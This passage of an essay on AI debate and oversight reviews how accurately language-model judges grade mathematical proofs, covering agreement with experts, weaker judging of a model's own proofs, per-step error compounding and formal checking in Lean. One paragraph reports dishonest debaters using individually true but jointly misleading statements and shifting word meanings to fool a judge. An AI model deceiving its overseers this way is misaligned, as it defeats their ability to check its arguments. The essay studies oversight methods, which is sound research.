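All of these methods need a judge who is reliable on small questions, but most of the evidence on proofs in ordinary mathematical language concerns verdicts on whole proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for competition problems. Thirteen experts, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded the proofs as correct or incorrect.

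The researchers then tested model judges on 292 of these proofs, 36% of which were correct. For several judges, the table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human grade.

| Judge | Single verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| o3 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

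Two experts grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 agreed with an expert. A judge that rejected every proof would score 64%, more than GPT-4.1 did. These judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

The human grades are imperfect too. If the experts' errors are independent, 90.4% agreement implies that each expert is wrong about 5% of the time, and GPT-5's true accuracy would be about 94%.

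Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 89.3% to 90.8%. If the verdicts were independent and equally likely to be wrong on every proof, the majority would be right 99% of the time. GPT-5 must therefore repeat most of its mistakes on the same proofs. Rechecking each step of a long derivation with the same model may not bring the error rate close to 1 in 10,000.

Judging a proof with a model other than the one that wrote it may help more. Three of the four models that judged both their own and other models' proofs were less accurate when judging their own. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the others.

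Giving the judges a correct reference solution did not significantly change their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and the largest gain was 4.7 points, for a small model. A judge given a correct proof can therefore still miss an error in another one. This suggests that a debater should point to the faulty step instead of only presenting a better proof.

The main results combine proofs of all lengths and cover only the overall verdict, so they can't show whether accuracy falls with length or depends on where the error occurs.

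Plotting accuracy against length would also require a good measure of length. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had a model shorten correct proofs as much as possible without changing their logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, so two proofs with the same word count may contain very different amounts of reasoning. They also used gpt-oss-120b to filter out wrong answers and incomplete solutions. In a sample of 200, the filter was right 93.5% of the time, based on GPT-5.4's verdicts and a manual review of cases where the two models disagreed. The filter's task was easier than judging an open-ended proof because the final answers were known.

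### Practical inferences and their limits

Requiring explicit steps gives an opponent something specific to dispute, and doubly-efficient debate depends on this. However, more steps also give the judge more chances to object wrongly. Suppose a correct proof has 200 steps and the judge has a 0.1% chance of wrongly objecting to each one. The judge would then accept the proof 82% of the time. Splitting each step into five would lower this to 37% unless the smaller steps were easier to judge, and the chance of a wrong objection would have to fall to 0.02% per step to keep acceptance at 82%. Petrov and colleagues note that detail helps novices but can make a proof cumbersome to verify. Some knowledge may also be hard to write as steps. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts often trust a conclusion because of experience that they can't turn into an argument for a layperson.

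Checking steps separately helps because models can reject errors shown in isolation that they make when writing a proof. It works less well when the fault lies in how the steps fit together. A judge who saw the ten 5% approximations one at a time could reasonably accept them all. Barnes and Christiano also found that dishonest debaters could make statements that were individually true but misleading together, or use a word in one sense early on and another later. To address misleading combinations, they let the debaters dispute whether the claims together support the answer. To address ambiguity, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement, which has no access to the later debate. The judge therefore needs some view of the whole argument as well as its parts.

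Formal tools can settle some disputed steps with near certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for the rest. Writing such proofs has been difficult for models. In a comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, the best formal model solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct informal proofs for almost 83% of the problems they evaluated. A more elaborate formal system reached 50%. These figures are from 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since.

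A formal check also covers only the formal statement. If the Lean version of the round-trip problem assumes that direct routes never cost more than detours, Lean can verify the 3/2 limit but not whether airfares meet that assumption. Lean also can't help with a subclaim that nobody knows how to prove or refute, such as the claim that a number has no factor below *X*.

Depth curves are unreliable beyond the depths tested. GPT-5.5's high accuracy on ProLong up to depth 16 gave little indication of its later decline, and error rates on Arkoudas and Batzoglou's shorter proofs poorly predicted those on their longest ones. Very different curves can also fit the same data. A judge that rejects 2% of correct proofs at 72 steps might do so at every length, or it might have a constant error rate per step. At 1,000 steps, it would accept 98% of correct proofs in the first case and about 75% in the second.

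Refusing to extrapolate is also a problem, because people may have to decide whether to trust a 1,000-step argument before anyone has tested judges at that length. Instead of choosing between 75% and 98%, they can test both predictions. A generator can easily produce correct 1,000-step proofs, and about twenty would usually be enough to distinguish between the two.
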